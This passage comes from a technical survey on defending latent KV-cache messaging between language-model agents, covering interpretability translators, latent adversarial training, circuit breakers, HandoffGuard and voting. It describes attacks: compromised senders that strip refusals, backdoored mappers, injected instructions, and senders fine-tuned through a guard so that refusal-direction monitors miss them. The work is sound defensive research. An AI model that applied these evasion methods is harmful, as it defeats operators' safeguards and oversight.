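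Wang and colleagues also built a detector that is given the direction of the attack, intending it as an upper bound on what detection could achieve. When the attack made PCA changes to keys and values, the detector caught 47% of attacks at strength 1 and raised false alarms on 25% of new clean runs. A threshold that looks safe on one set of clean runs may therefore fail on another, so operators need to check it on new traffic.

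Even a false-alarm rate of 4.4% is a problem when attacks are rare. If an attacker altered one message in 1,000 and the detector caught 85% of the altered messages, only about one alarm in 50 would be real, so discarding every flagged message would mostly discard unaltered ones.

Neither group tested these checks on the attacks that Baser and colleagues carried out without writing any tensors. The caches in those attacks came from a model processing text normally, so there is little reason to expect them to be an unusual size.

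### Putting hidden states into words

Translating a message into language could show what it is about, which measuring its size can't. Liu lists the need for extra tools to do this among the main drawbacks of latent messages. The existing tools come from interpretability research, which studies how models work internally.

Ghandeharioun and colleagues introduced Patchscopes in 2024. It inserts a hidden state from the model under study into a new prompt, such as an unfinished sentence about the name of a city. A model's completion of that prompt serves as a description of the hidden state. Patchscopes needs no training if the same model produces the state and completes the prompt, but using two different models requires a fitted map to convert the states.

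LatentQA, which Pan and colleagues introduced the same year, trains a translator to answer questions about a model's hidden states. In the training conversations, a system prompt tells the model how to behave, for instance to talk like a pirate. The translator receives the model's hidden states and learns to answer questions about, for example, the assistant's tone.

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, extended this approach to a wider range of questions. An activation oracle is a fine-tuned copy of the model whose states it describes. It is trained on questions about system prompts, yes-or-no questions about a text's properties, and a task in which it receives the states for up to 20 tokens and predicts the tokens before or after them. The last task needs no human labels, so any text can supply examples. Training on about a million examples took 10 GPU-hours for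 Qwen3-8B and 90 for Llama 3.3 70B.

The oracle's prompt contains a placeholder token for each hidden state. After the second layer, the method adds the state v to the oracle's own state h at the placeholder:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖.

This scales every state to the same length, so the oracle accepts states from different layers without recalibration. It also discards each state's original size, so an oracle of this kind couldn't detect an attack that only rescales a hidden state. For example, multiplying v by 8 leaves h′ unchanged. An inspector using such an oracle would still need a separate size check.

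Karvonen and colleagues usually feed their oracle states from one layer at a time. The oracle in *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) receives states from every layer of Qwen3.6-27B, each inserted at the oracle's matching layer. This design would suit a latent channel better, because a KV cache also enters the receiver at every layer.

### Descriptions scored by reconstruction

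Researchers can train an oracle only on questions whose answers they already know. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that avoids this limit by scoring a description on how well another model can rebuild the original state from it.

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) has two parts. A verbaliser turns a hidden state h into a description z, and a reconstructor turns z back into an estimate ĥ. Training reduces the average squared error,

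L = E‖h − ĥ‖².

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for descriptions that lead to smaller reconstruction errors. Both parts start as copies of the model under study, and training them directly from there was unstable, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained them on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5.

The fraction of variance explained is 1 minus the reconstruction error L divided by the error from always guessing the average state. It rose from about 0.3–0.4 after training on the summaries to 0.6–0.8 at the end of training. In one test, the researchers took a description of a state in which Claude Opus 4.6 was planning a rhyme, changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout, and used the reconstructor to turn the edit into a steering vector. Steering with this vector changed the rhyme as intended about half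 the time, which is evidence that the description captured something the model was using.

A description can score well and still omit an attacker's change. NLAs scale states to length 1, so omitting a change one tenth as long as the state adds only about 0.01 to the squared error. If the states have a variance of 0.5, an NLA that explains 60 to 80% of it leaves an error of 0.1 to 0.2. Training therefore does little to reward the verbaliser for mentioning the change, however much the change affects the receiver.

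*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) raises the concern that a description may give the reconstructor enough clues to identify the original state without explaining what the model was doing when it produced that state. The reconstructor estimates the original state from the state a model reaches after reading the description inside a fixed prompt.

### How often the descriptions are right

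Many of the tests use models with a secret that never appears in their input. For example, one set of models learned to give hints about a word without saying it. Karvonen and colleagues tested oracles on such models, and *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested NLAs on them. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) instead tested the two older methods on ordinary facts, such as a country's currency.

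| Method | What it had to recover | Correct | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patchscopes | Ordinary facts, Llama 3.1 8B | 38% | 64% from the text alone |
| LatentQA | Ordinary facts, Llama 3.1 8B | 64% | 64% from the text alone |
| Activation oracle | Secret word, Gemma 2 9B | 21% | 4% for the best earlier interpretability method |
| Activation oracle | Encoded extra instruction, Llama 3.3 70B | 59% | 52% for the best earlier interpretability method |
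| Activation oracle | Facts about invented people, three open models | About 14% | About 5% for an untrained model |
| Activation oracle | Facts about invented people, Claude Haiku 3.5 | 35% | – |
| NLA | Secret word, fine-tuned copies of four models | 14–27% of positions | – |

The encoded instruction is the test here that most resembles a planted command in a latent message. The model received it in base64, an encoding that people can't easily read, and learned to follow it without revealing it. An oracle that identifies such an instruction 59% of the time could help an investigator, but it would miss too many to work as a filter.

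Wrong answers are hard to recognise. Karvonen and colleagues report that their oracles often guess because they never learned to express uncertainty. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites a test of the released Qwen3 oracles on safety tasks, in which about half of the free-text answers were too generic to check. The paper also cites a partial remedy, which is to sample several answers and keep only those that agree often enough.

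NLAs invent details too. When the input was a text about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the text didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about a text's general theme were more reliable than names or quotations, and that claims were more often true when they recurred at several positions. Removing a true claim from a description usually worsened the reconstruction more than removing a false one, but the pattern was too noisy to check individual claims. These comparisons cover only claims about the input text, since nobody has a correct record of what a model was thinking to compare against.

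More training doesn't reliably solve this. In Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' tests on Claude models, the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat while the descriptions became more informative. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) reports that on Qwen, Gemma and Apertus models, unsupported details increased with training. The paper proposes Flow-NLA, which scores a description by the whole range of states that would fit it instead of by a single best guess. Flow-NLA kept the gains in usefulness and slowed the growth in unsupported details.

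In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) reduced false claims in NLA descriptions and let NLAs use several layers and positions at once. They tested whether the descriptions could reveal hidden knowledge, show that a hint had misled a model, or expose a silent fabrication. All the scores improved early in training, but some fell as training continued. Reconstruction quality is therefore an unreliable guide to when an NLA is ready for security work.

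### Whose knowledge is in the description?

A translator is a language model, so it can answer correctly from its own knowledge rather than from the hidden state. Li and colleagues tested for this by giving a model the original text and the question, but no hidden states. As the table shows, this model matched LatentQA and beat Patchscopes.

They then trained a model on biographies of invented people with invented tastes, such as foods that don't exist. Translators that hadn't seen the biographies scored zero on all six attributes. After training on a larger set of such biographies, the translators scored 15 to 33% for LatentQA and 18 to 47% for Patchscopes.

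Li and colleagues also gave the trained translators hidden states from a model that had never seen the biographies. These hidden states didn't contain the facts, so a faithful translator should have scored zero, but LatentQA scored 12 to 45% and Patchscopes 24 to 50%. Each attribute had at most ten possible answers, so lucky guesses account for some of this. Even so, the guesses came from the translator, and the scores were about as high as when the model under study did know the facts.

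Later oracles do get some information from the state. In Karvonen and colleagues' version of the test, the oracle hadn't seen the biographies either, and broader training raised its accuracy only from about 5% to 14%.

*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens* describes the usual objection to these methods, that a translator may reconstruct the text the model was reading and answer from that. This is a serious flaw for interpretability research, since the researcher already has the text. An inspector of latent messages often doesn't have it, so recovering it would be useful, as it is for an eavesdropper. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) make the reconstruction an explicit step in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*. Their system, AVPO, first writes out the text it infers from a hidden state, then has a separate model answer questions about it. An inspector can read the intermediate text to see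 what an answer is based on.

Translating a cache into text works only if the cache corresponds to some text. A cache that an attacker has altered may not, and a translator that reconstructs the most plausible text could then produce a harmless one.

A simple control can show whether a description depends on the state. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) keeps a list of candidate phrases fixed, swaps in a different hidden state and checks whether the ranking of the phrases changes. If the ranking stays the same, the translator is relying on something other than the state. A description can also leave out something the state contains. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes between what a state contains and what an oracle can put into words, and reports oracles with blind spots for particular concepts. An inspector therefore can't assume that a message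 lacks a topic because the description doesn't mention it.

Reading another model's states is harder still. When Li and colleagues trained a Ministral translator to read Llama 3.1 8B's states, its accuracy ranged from 0 to 20%, compared with 41 to 84% for a Llama translator. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) reports better results using a small adapter for each source model to convert that model's states into a form one shared translator can read. The method was competitive with translators that read their own model's states, so a single translator might eventually be enough to inspect messages in a system of mixed models.

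### Tests on messages between models

No published study seems to have tested these translators on messages that one model sends to another. Most would need adapting first, because they read hidden states, usually from the middle or later layers, while a KV cache contains keys and values. On models such as Llama 3.1 8B, an inspector can't simply convert these back into hidden states. Interlat's messages are closer to what the translators read, but they are last-layer hidden states that an adapter rescales.

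One workaround might be to load the message into the receiver in isolation, stop before it answers, and translate the receiver's hidden state at the last prompt token. Baser and colleagues found that this state revealed a loss of refusal after a handoff, so it might reveal other effects too. Nobody appears to have tried translating it.

Studies of real latent messages have instead tested whether the content matters. *When Does Latent Communication Pay?* (2026) swaps KV caches between examples, so that each receiver gets a message about a different problem, and changes nothing else. If accuracy doesn't fall, the receiver wasn't using the specific content of the message. The swapped caches are all genuine, so the test doesn't confuse the effect of losing that content with the effect of an abnormal input.

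*Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (2026) uses measures from earlier research on agents that develop their own signals. The measures test whether a message reflects what the sender knows and whether it changes what the receiver does. *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* (2026) notes that a receiver may benefit from having any message at all, from the content of a particular message, or from the identity of its sender, and that showing one of these benefits doesn't establish the others.

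*Augment the Cache, Replace the Activation* (2026) cites an audit by Zhang and Emu, which found that agents can appear to communicate while the channel between them carries little information. An operator who finds this in their own system has a good reason to remove the channel, because an attacker can still do harm by altering messages that contribute nothing useful.

*HyLaT* (2026) comes closer to examining what the messages contain. Its agents exchange both text and latent vectors. In the second round, each agent's latent reasoning attended mostly to the other agent's vectors from the first round, and the vectors clustered by subject area. This suggests that the vectors carry information about the topic, but the paper acknowledges that attention patterns alone don't explain what caused an answer. An inspector could perhaps use these clusters to notice an off-topic message, but not to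 detect a wrong number in a message that is on topic.

### Faithful and robust translation

A translator that works well on honest messages may still fail on hostile ones. A translation is faithful if it correctly describes the contents of an honest sender's message. It is robust if it also exposes harmful changes. That is, for every m′ in A(m), the set of messages an attacker can produce from m, either the description leads the inspector to reject m′, or the receiver's behaviour stays within the tolerance ε of its native run.

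The training methods aim only for faithfulness. An NLA minimises its average error over states that a model produces while reading ordinary text, and a low average does not rule out a large error on a state constructed by an attacker. A description may also get a message's topic right but omit a small change that makes the receiver stop refusing. If the translator fills gaps with its own knowledge, as Li and colleagues found, an altered state could produce a fluent, reassuring description of what the message should have contained.

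No published study seems to have tested any of these translators on latent messages that an attacker has altered. The nearest evidence comes from states that researchers changed in a known way. Karvonen and colleagues cite a finding by Lindsey that models can sometimes notice when someone is steering them and name the concept involved. The results with secret words also show that a translator can still work, at least some of the time, when the sender's weights have changed. But in neither case was anyone trying to mislead the translator. Brito and Baquero's trained detector had some success until the attacker took it into account, and an attacker with a copy of the translator might be able to evade it in the same way.

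Routinely translating messages into text would also be slow, because the translator has to write text, and writing takes up most of the time in a text exchange. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues generated descriptions at 50 positions in each transcript to find out whether a model suspected that it was being tested. Doing this for every message would probably take longer than having the sender write in text.

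Translation is therefore better suited to investigating an incident than to screening traffic. If the original text is available, an investigator can recompute the honest message and translate the difference between it and the message that was received. Karvonen and colleagues similarly gave the oracle the difference between a model's states before and after fine-tuning. An auditing agent using the oracle's answers could typically identify the subject of the fine-tuning, such as risky financial advice, even when the prompt was unrelated to it.

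Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used NLAs to investigate why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or other languages. The NLA descriptions suggested that the model had taken the user for a native speaker of the language it answered in. This led the team to suspect faulty training data, which they confirmed by finding translated prompts paired with untranslated answers.

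## Correcting messages and training the receiver

A receiver may be able to use a message safely even when nobody can tell whether the message is safe. Developers can train the receiver to behave well even when its internal state is disturbed. Operators can correct a message before the receiver uses it, or limit how much any one sender affects the answer. Researchers developed the main training methods in 2024 to protect single models, so the evidence for them comes mostly from models that read their own prompts.

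### Training on disturbed hidden states

In ordinary adversarial training, a program searches for inputs that make a model misbehave, and the developer trains the model to behave well on them. Latent adversarial training (LAT) searches for harmful changes to the model's hidden states instead. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, 2024) used LAT to strengthen refusals, among other things.

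They treat the model as two functions. The first, f, turns a prompt x into hidden states, and the second, g, turns those states into a reply. Each harmful prompt in the training data comes with a refusal y and a harmful reply ỹ. Every training step has two stages:

1. The attack looks for a change δ to the hidden states, no longer than a bound ε, that makes the harmful reply as likely as possible. It minimises L(g(f(x) + δ), ỹ), where L is low when the model gives a reply a high probability.
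2. The defence keeps δ in place and adjusts the model's weights to make the refusal likely, by minimising L(g(f(x) + δ), y).

The attack uses projected gradient descent, which follows the gradient in small steps and scales δ back whenever it exceeds the bound. Sheshadri and colleagues changed the hidden states only at the prompt's token positions, at four layers spread through the model, with a separate bound for each layer. They also trained on ordinary conversations to preserve the model's usual behaviour.

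Changing the prompt's hidden states during training resembles what happens in a latent channel, because it also changes the keys and values that later layers compute from those states. The model is therefore trained to answer from an altered cache. However, the training covers only changes within ε, and an attacker who can write tensors can make larger ones.

On Llama 3 8B, a prefilling attack, in which the attacker writes the first words of the model's reply, succeeded 48.8% of the time before any extra training. Ordinary refusal training cut this to 13.5%, and a combination of refusal training, LAT and similar training on input embeddings cut it to 6.8%. Optimised suffixes succeeded 19.7% of the time before extra training, 3.9% after refusal training and 0.9% after the combination. The combination also lowered the MMLU score from 63.8% to 61.3%. This comparison doesn't separate the effects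 of LAT and the embedding training. All six attacks in the evaluation worked through text, and Sheshadri and colleagues also found some working jailbreaks by hand.

Later tests with published text attacks gave similar results. *MixAT* (2025) reports that BEAST, an automated jailbreak attack, succeeded 12.5% of the time on an undefended Llama 3 8B and 2.5% of the time on a version trained with LAT.

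In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, Abbas and Petrova (2025) attacked the internal states of several versions of Llama 2 7B by removing the refusal direction. The version trained with latent adversarial training (LAT) resisted the attack better than versions with other safety training when the direction came from another model, but it was more vulnerable when the direction came from the LAT version itself. They attribute this to LAT concentrating refusal into fewer dimensions, which makes it easier to find and remove. An attacker who has downloaded an open-weight receiver can compute the direction from that receiver, so LAT could make this attack easier.

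*Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) reduces the compute needed for training by updating far fewer parameters. Its experiments use language models as classifiers, and it leaves open-ended replies to future work.

### Circuit breakers

LAT trains a model to give the right reply under attack. Circuit breakers instead try to stop the model from completing a harmful reply, whatever prompted it. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), a different group from the developers of LatentMAS, introduced the method in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*.

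The training compares the model's hidden states with those of a frozen copy of the original. For harmful text, the loss is

max(0, cos(h_original, h_new)),

where cos is the cosine similarity. Minimising it pushes the new states until they are perpendicular to the old ones, so the model loses the states from which it would have continued the harmful reply. For harmless text and proper refusals, the loss is the distance ‖h_original − h_new‖, which keeps the states where they were. The weight on the first loss starts high and falls by half during training, while the weight on the second rises from zero. The harmful examples often contain only the harmful reply, without the request, because the request would trigger an ordinary refusal.

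On Llama 3 8B, the average success rate across ten test conditions, including plain requests, fell from 38.1% to 3.8%, with almost no loss of general ability. The success rate fell from 91.2% to 8.7% for an attack that steered the model's internal states directly, and from 80.4% to 9.6% for an attack on the input embeddings.

A month later, *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* overturned the embedding result. It changed the attack on the embeddings and reached a 100% success rate against both circuit-breaker models, as the 2024 re-evaluation reports. In 2025, *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* showed that text attacks could also succeed. Such attacks usually try to make the model begin with an agreeable phrase, which worked on 2% of requests. Optimising for a harmful reply as a whole raised the success rate to 23%, and to as much as 50% in the strongest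 variant.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) then tested circuit breakers and eleven other defences. They adapted their attacks to each defence and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although the original papers had mostly reported rates near zero. The twelve include Meta-SecAlign, the injection defence that Baser and colleagues used in their handoff tests. Its native rate of 0.4% on AlpacaFarm was measured against fixed, published attacks, so a determined attacker could probably do better even without a handoff.

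No published study seems to have given another model's cache to a receiver trained with LAT or circuit breakers. Circuit breakers might help because they act on the states a model forms while it writes a harmful reply, and a receiver computes those states itself even after a handoff. But the states also depend on the sender's cache, so an operator would have to test the defence before relying on it.

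### Adding refusals to the mapper's data

Baser and colleagues tested three defences that leave the receiver's weights unchanged. They focused on compromised senders because replacing the sender with a model that doesn't refuse had weakened the receiver in all 24 of their settings.

The simplest defence is to change the data used to fit the mapper. The ridge mapper for Qwen was refitted on web text plus 500 harmful requests, each followed by a refusal. With an altered sender, this cut the receiver's rate of harmful compliance from 51.6% to about 32%, compared with 20.5% when the receiver read the requests itself. Perplexity on ordinary text rose only slightly, from 8.36 to at most 8.48.

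This removes about three fifths of the harm that the altered sender adds. The rest remains because a mapper translates what it receives, and the altered sender's cache already reflects a decision to comply. The result comes from one mapper on one pair of models. The test requests and the refusals came from the same two benchmarks, HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, and Baser and colleagues don't report whether the test requests overlap with those used for the refusals. If they do, the improvement on new requests could be smaller.

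### VReparo: moving values back towards normal

VReparo, which Lin and colleagues proposed for caches shared between variants of one model, corrects the converted cache. For each layer and attention head, it fits an affine map, v → Av + b, that moves the incoming values towards those the receiver would have computed. The fit keeps A close to the identity matrix. The operator sets the strength of the correction separately, using a rule that limits how many harmless prompts the receiver refuses.

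Baser and colleagues applied VReparo after every mapper. It worked well when nobody had tampered with the sender. With the Qwen ridge mapper, harmful compliance with a role-play jailbreak fell from 54.7% to 27.7%, close to the native rate of 26.4%. Harmful compliance with an older set of optimised suffixes, prepared without VReparo in mind, fell from 50.0% to 15.0%.

VReparo was much less effective against a compromised sender. Compliance reached 26.7 to 56.2% on Qwen, depending on the mapper, and up to 58.8% on Llama, compared with native rates of 18.8% and 30.0%. VReparo learns a fixed correction for errors in honest transfers, which doesn't turn a compliant sender's cache into a cautious one.

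An attacker who knows the correction can also optimise suffixes through it, because it is a simple differentiable function. Suffixes designed this way succeeded 36% of the time on Qwen and 31 to 54% on Llama. When the receivers read the same suffixes directly, the success rates were 5% on Qwen and 7 to 18% on Llama.

VReparo's selection rule also missed six of the eight Llama mappers with a hidden backdoor, choosing no correction for them. With one honest Llama mapper, the correction cut the GSM8K score from 42.8% to 5.6%. An operator who adds a correction like this needs to repeat the capability tests as well as the safety tests.

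### HandoffGuard: reproducing the receiver's own reply

The third defence, HandoffGuard, is Baser and colleagues' own. LCGuard, the privacy defence by Asif and colleagues, transforms a cache before the sender releases it. HandoffGuard moves the transformation to the receiver's side and trains it against a compromised sender. For every converted token, at each layer, it applies the correction

[k; v] ← [k; v] + r U GELU(D[k/‖k‖; v/‖v‖]).

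Here [k; v] is the token's keys and values, across all attention heads, joined into one vector. D compresses the normalised vector to 64 numbers, GELU is a standard nonlinear function, and U expands the result to full size. The factor r scales the correction to the typical size of the token's entries. U starts at zero, so an untrained guard changes nothing. The guard applies the correction before the rotation that encodes position.

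In training, the receiver first reads a prompt x itself and writes a reply y. The guard G then learns to correct the cache so that the receiver is as likely to write y when it continues from the corrected cache, G(M(S′(x + δ))), as when it reads x itself. Here M is the mapper, S′ is a sender that may no longer refuse harmful requests, and δ is an optional disturbance to the sender's input embeddings.

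Training minimises the Kullback–Leibler distance given with the definition of robust decoding, computed over the first 32 tokens of the reply and averaged over prompts and senders. This objective rewards the receiver's normal behaviour of refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones.

The standard version of the guard trains alternately on honest and altered senders, without a disturbance. The stronger version adds a disturbance, δ, on half of the training steps. As in LAT, an attack chooses δ to produce a harmful reply, keeping its size within a tenth of each embedding's norm. Unlike in LAT, only the guard learns, while the receiver stays the same. Both versions trained for 1,000 steps on 1,000 prompts, of which 400 were harmful, 400 harmless and 200 borderline.

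| Receiver | Native run | Altered sender, no guard | Standard guard | Stronger guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 18.8% | 60.4% | 23.3% | 16.2% |
| Ministral 3 14B | 25.0% | 57.1% | 26.2% | 9.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.0% | 51.7% | 26.7% | 14.6% |

The table gives harmful compliance on HarmBench. The standard guard brought all three receivers within 4.5 percentage points of their native rates. It also moved compliance towards the native rate when the sender was honest, in line with its objective. The unguarded Llama handoff had made the receiver safer than usual, lowering compliance from the native 30.0% to 14.2%, and the guard raised it to 19.6%.

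The standard guard cut compliance on StrongREJECT from 30.4% to 1.9% for Qwen, from 47.3% to 6.1% for Ministral and from 16.6% to 4.2% for Llama. The native rates on that benchmark were between 0.3% and 2.2%.

These results are limited because the guard was trained and tested on the same altered sender. Baser and colleagues make no claim about altered senders that the guard hasn't seen. They did test the stronger guard with a different mapper, CacheBridge. Without retraining, it also worked on Llama, but on Qwen it cut compliance only from 55.0% to 33.8%. Retraining it for CacheBridge lowered the rate to 19.6%. An operator who replaces a mapper should therefore expect to retrain the guard.

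### What the guard costs

HandoffGuard adds little computation. The version for Ministral has about 10 million parameters, compared with about a billion for its mapper. On long prompts, it adds 3.6 to 8.2% of the time the receiver would need to read the prompt itself.

The standard guard also does little harm to ordinary use. Compared with an unguarded handoff, it lowered MMLU scores by at most 1.8 points and raised GSM8K scores by up to 10.0. Refusals of harmless prompts stayed within 1.2 points of the native rate. The guard also removed most of the extra risk from published jailbreak templates. On Llama, however, both guards made one group of templates more successful, with harmful compliance rising to between 45% and 62%, compared with 29.6% natively.

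The stronger guard refuses requests much more often, including harmless ones. On Llama, it refused 14.0% of harmless prompts from XSTest, a benchmark for excessive caution, compared with a native rate of 6.8%. It also refused 87.4% of harmless requests that used a role-play template. It therefore complies with fewer harmful requests partly because it is more cautious in general, and Baser and colleagues recommend the standard guard by default.

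Neither version of the guard restores a receiver's defence against planted instructions. Baser and colleagues tested the Llama guards with Meta-SecAlign-8B, the defended receiver. The standard guard cut the share of planted instructions that the receiver followed from 29.6% to 10.0%, and the stronger guard cut it to zero. But this was mostly because the receiver refused the user's whole request.

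| | Injections followed | Requests with an injection refused | Clean requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard guard | 10.0% | 24.2% | 0% |
| Stronger guard | 0% | 94% | 18% |

Failing closed is safer than obeying the attacker, but it lets anyone who can edit a web page stop the assistant from using that page. The protection also might not extend to other injections. The planted instruction was to print "Hacked!", and Baser and colleagues think the guard treated this as a harmful request because it was trained on harmful requests. An injected instruction to do something ordinary, such as recommend a particular product, may not look harmful enough to trigger a refusal.

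### A sender trained against the guard

How much attackers gained from knowing the guard's weights depended on the attack. Attackers who made small changes to the sender's input embeddings needed about twice the perturbation radius to succeed through the stronger guard. At a radius of a tenth of the embedding norm, the guard cut their success rate from 53% to 20% on Qwen and from 83% to 43% on Llama, still above the native rates. Optimised suffixes succeeded no more often through the guard than without it, although those tests used only 10 or 20 requests per model pair.

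The most successful attacker fine-tuned the altered sender so that its cache would still produce agreeable replies after the guard corrected it. The table shows harmful compliance when the stronger guard was in place.

| Sender | Qwen3 | Ministral 3 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered, as in training | 16.2% | 9.2% | 14.6% |
| Fine-tuned further, without the guard | 12.1% | – | 9.2% |
| Fine-tuned further, through the guard | 87.5% | 73.3% | 75.0% |

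On Qwen, the guard gave no protection against this sender, since a fine-tuned sender reached 80.0% without the guard. Baser and colleagues call the attack costly, but it took only 300 training steps on a small adapter, which seems feasible for anyone who can run the models.

An altered sender normally weakens the refusal direction in the receiver's state at the last prompt token, and the guard restores it. After the extra fine-tuning, the refusal direction kept its normal strength, but the cache made the receiver begin its answer with words such as "Sure, here is" and then continue from there. A monitor that checked only the refusal direction would have missed this attack.

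Baser and colleagues conclude that the guard's weights must stay private. That may not be enough, because an attacker could train a similar guard from the published recipe and fine-tune a sender against it. In their tests, a sender fine-tuned with no guard failed, but they did not test one fine-tuned against a substitute guard. They ran these tests only on the stronger guard, so nobody knows how the recommended version would perform. Authenticating the sender remains necessary either way.

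### Voting over groups of senders

When several senders contribute, the receiver can limit each sender's influence without assessing individual messages. It answers the question many times, each time using a different small group of messages, and returns the most common answer. A bad sender can affect only the answers from groups that include its messages.

ROBOSAC, the vehicle defence in *Among Us*, combines random groups with the vehicle's own sensors. Certified defences in multi-agent reinforcement learning, where agents learn by trial and error to act on each other's messages, rely on the vote alone. With n senders, b of them bad, and groups of k messages, the share of groups with no bad sender is

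C(n − b, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. If more than half of all the groups are clean and give the right answer, the vote is right whatever the bad senders do. Unlike a certified radius, this guarantee puts no limit on how much a bad sender can change its own message.

Suppose two of nine senders are bad. Of the 36 possible pairs, 21 (58%) contain only honest senders. Of the 84 possible triples, only 35 (42%) do. The guarantee therefore holds for pairs but not for triples.

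| Bad senders out of nine | Single messages | Pairs | Triples | Groups of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89% | 78% | 67% | 56% |
| 2 | 78% | 58% | 42% | 28% |
| 3 | 67% | 42% | 24% | 12% |

Even with pairs, the receiver has to answer correctly from at least 19 of the 21 clean pairs, because a majority of 36 votes is 19. It also has to run 36 times per question, which would probably cancel the time saved by using latent messages. The answers have to be easy to compare, such as multiple-choice letters or numbers. Software patches are harder to compare because two correct ones may share hardly any lines.

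Voting also requires the senders to work separately. In a chain such as LatentMAS, each message contains the caches of earlier models, so a bad planner affects every message that follows. Voting makes more sense in Brito and Baquero's system, where the specialists work in parallel.

### When only one sender has the evidence

Voting relies on the senders having roughly the same information, so that a small group of them can answer the question. But systems often use several specialists because each has different information.

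Suppose an answer depends on a fact that only one of the nine senders has read. That sender belongs to 8 of the 36 pairs, so at most 22% of the votes can take the fact into account. If the answer needs facts from two particular senders, only one pair contains both. Even if every sender were honest, the receiver's uninformed answers would outvote its informed ones.

Brito and Baquero's experiments provide evidence of this. Their version of HiddenBench has 253 hidden facts, each given to exactly one specialist. With no attack, a majority vote among specialists who answered on their own got 12 of 65 questions right (18%), slightly below the average specialist's 20%. The coordinator got 22 right when it combined all the caches.

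Methods from distributed training have the same weakness. Krum protects a training run from hostile participants by choosing the update that is closest to its neighbours. Other methods take the median of each number across the updates. Brito and Baquero point out that an honest specialist can be an outlier because it had information the others lacked. Taking the median of several caches also makes little sense when they come from different texts, because the same position in each cache stands for a different word.

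An operator can create the necessary overlap by giving each document to several senders. Outvoting b bad senders on every document requires 2b + 1 senders to read each one, so protecting against one bad sender triples the reading. The extra senders don't help if the same attack affects them all. A planted instruction in a web page reaches every sender that reads the page, and a tampered model affects every sender that runs it.

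### Letting the receiver read the text

The simpler alternative is to give the receiver the text and let it compute its own cache. The receiver then behaves as in the native run by definition, and altering a cache, sender or mapper cannot affect it. Its safety training and injection defence work as its developer intended. The operator still has to authenticate the text, and a false statement or jailbreak in it is still as dangerous as it would be for the receiver alone.

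This is possible only when the content exists as text. User prompts, web pages and documents already do, so a second reading requires only the prefill. A LatentMAS agent's reasoning is not written out, so the receiver has no text to read. Making the agent write it out would bring back the slow generation that the method avoids.

For a long input of 32,000 tokens, Qwen3 32B needed about 7 seconds for a fresh prefill, compared with 0.28 seconds for a converted cache. If HandoffGuard's overhead were the same share of prefill time at this length, it would add 0.25 to 0.57 seconds. A guarded handoff would then still be at least eight times faster than reading the text again.

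Recomputing only part of the cache can recover accuracy while keeping some of the speedup. *Budgeted Cache Repair for Cross-Context KV-Cache Reuse* (2026) studies passages whose stored caches come from a different context. Plain reuse lowered the GSM8K score by 13.7 points. Recomputing a fixed budget of entries restored the score while still reusing about 63% of the cache, but the speedup fell from 7.63× to 2.85×. The experiments did not include an attacker, and in a hostile setting the reused entries could still carry the attacker's influence, as they did with HijackKV.

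A more promising compromise is for the receiver to read untrusted pages itself and accept converted caches only for material from trusted senders. Any converted history earlier in the context would still affect how the receiver encodes a page, so it is safest to read the page in a fresh context. At the rate measured for Qwen3 32B, the receiver would take roughly 0.4 seconds to read a 2,000-token page.

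## Testing a claim of robustness

A fall in an attack's success rate from 60% to 23% is not enough to show that a defence works, because a weak attack or a receiver that refuses everything could also produce it. To rule out such errors, a tester should first fix the threat model, run the receiver natively and measure the channel with no defence. The tester should then run the controls, test the defence, test it again against an attacker who knows how it works, and finally measure how it affects performance in ordinary use.

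### The threat model and the two baselines

Writing down the threat model before running any attack prevents testers from presenting a result against one attacker as evidence about another. Brito and Baquero avoid this mistake when they reuse caches from their compromised-specialist attacks to measure how well the coordinator recovers after rejecting a message. They don't claim that their authentication check would catch a compromised specialist.

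The tester should fix the scoring rule and any thresholds at the same time, using separate data. Baser and colleagues used 60 HarmBench requests only for development and kept every evaluation prompt out of the guard's training data. Brito and Baquero chose the threshold for their size check after seeing the attacks, so its perfect record on crude tampering probably overstates how well it works.

The native run guards against a different mistake, blaming the handoff for something the receiver would have done anyway. It needs the same attack text, chat template and decoding settings as the run through the channel. For example, a role-play jailbreak made Qwen3 32B comply with 54.7% of requests after one handoff. The right baseline is its 26.4% compliance rate when it read the same jailbreak itself, which gives a rise of 28.3 points. Using its 18.8% rate on plain requests would inflate the rise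 to 35.9 points, and that rate comes from a different set of requests.

Next, the tester measures the undefended channel with and without an attack. Otherwise, the tester can credit a defence with an effect of the mapper. One Llama mapper roughly halved harmful compliance with no defence in place, so any guard added to it would have looked effective compared with the native rate.

These figures should come from the same experiment as the defended ones. Baser and colleagues refitted their mappers for the guard tests. With an altered Qwen sender and no guard, compliance was 60.4% in those tests, compared with 53.4% in the main ones. Taking one figure from each experiment could make the same defence look 7 points better or worse.

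### Four controls

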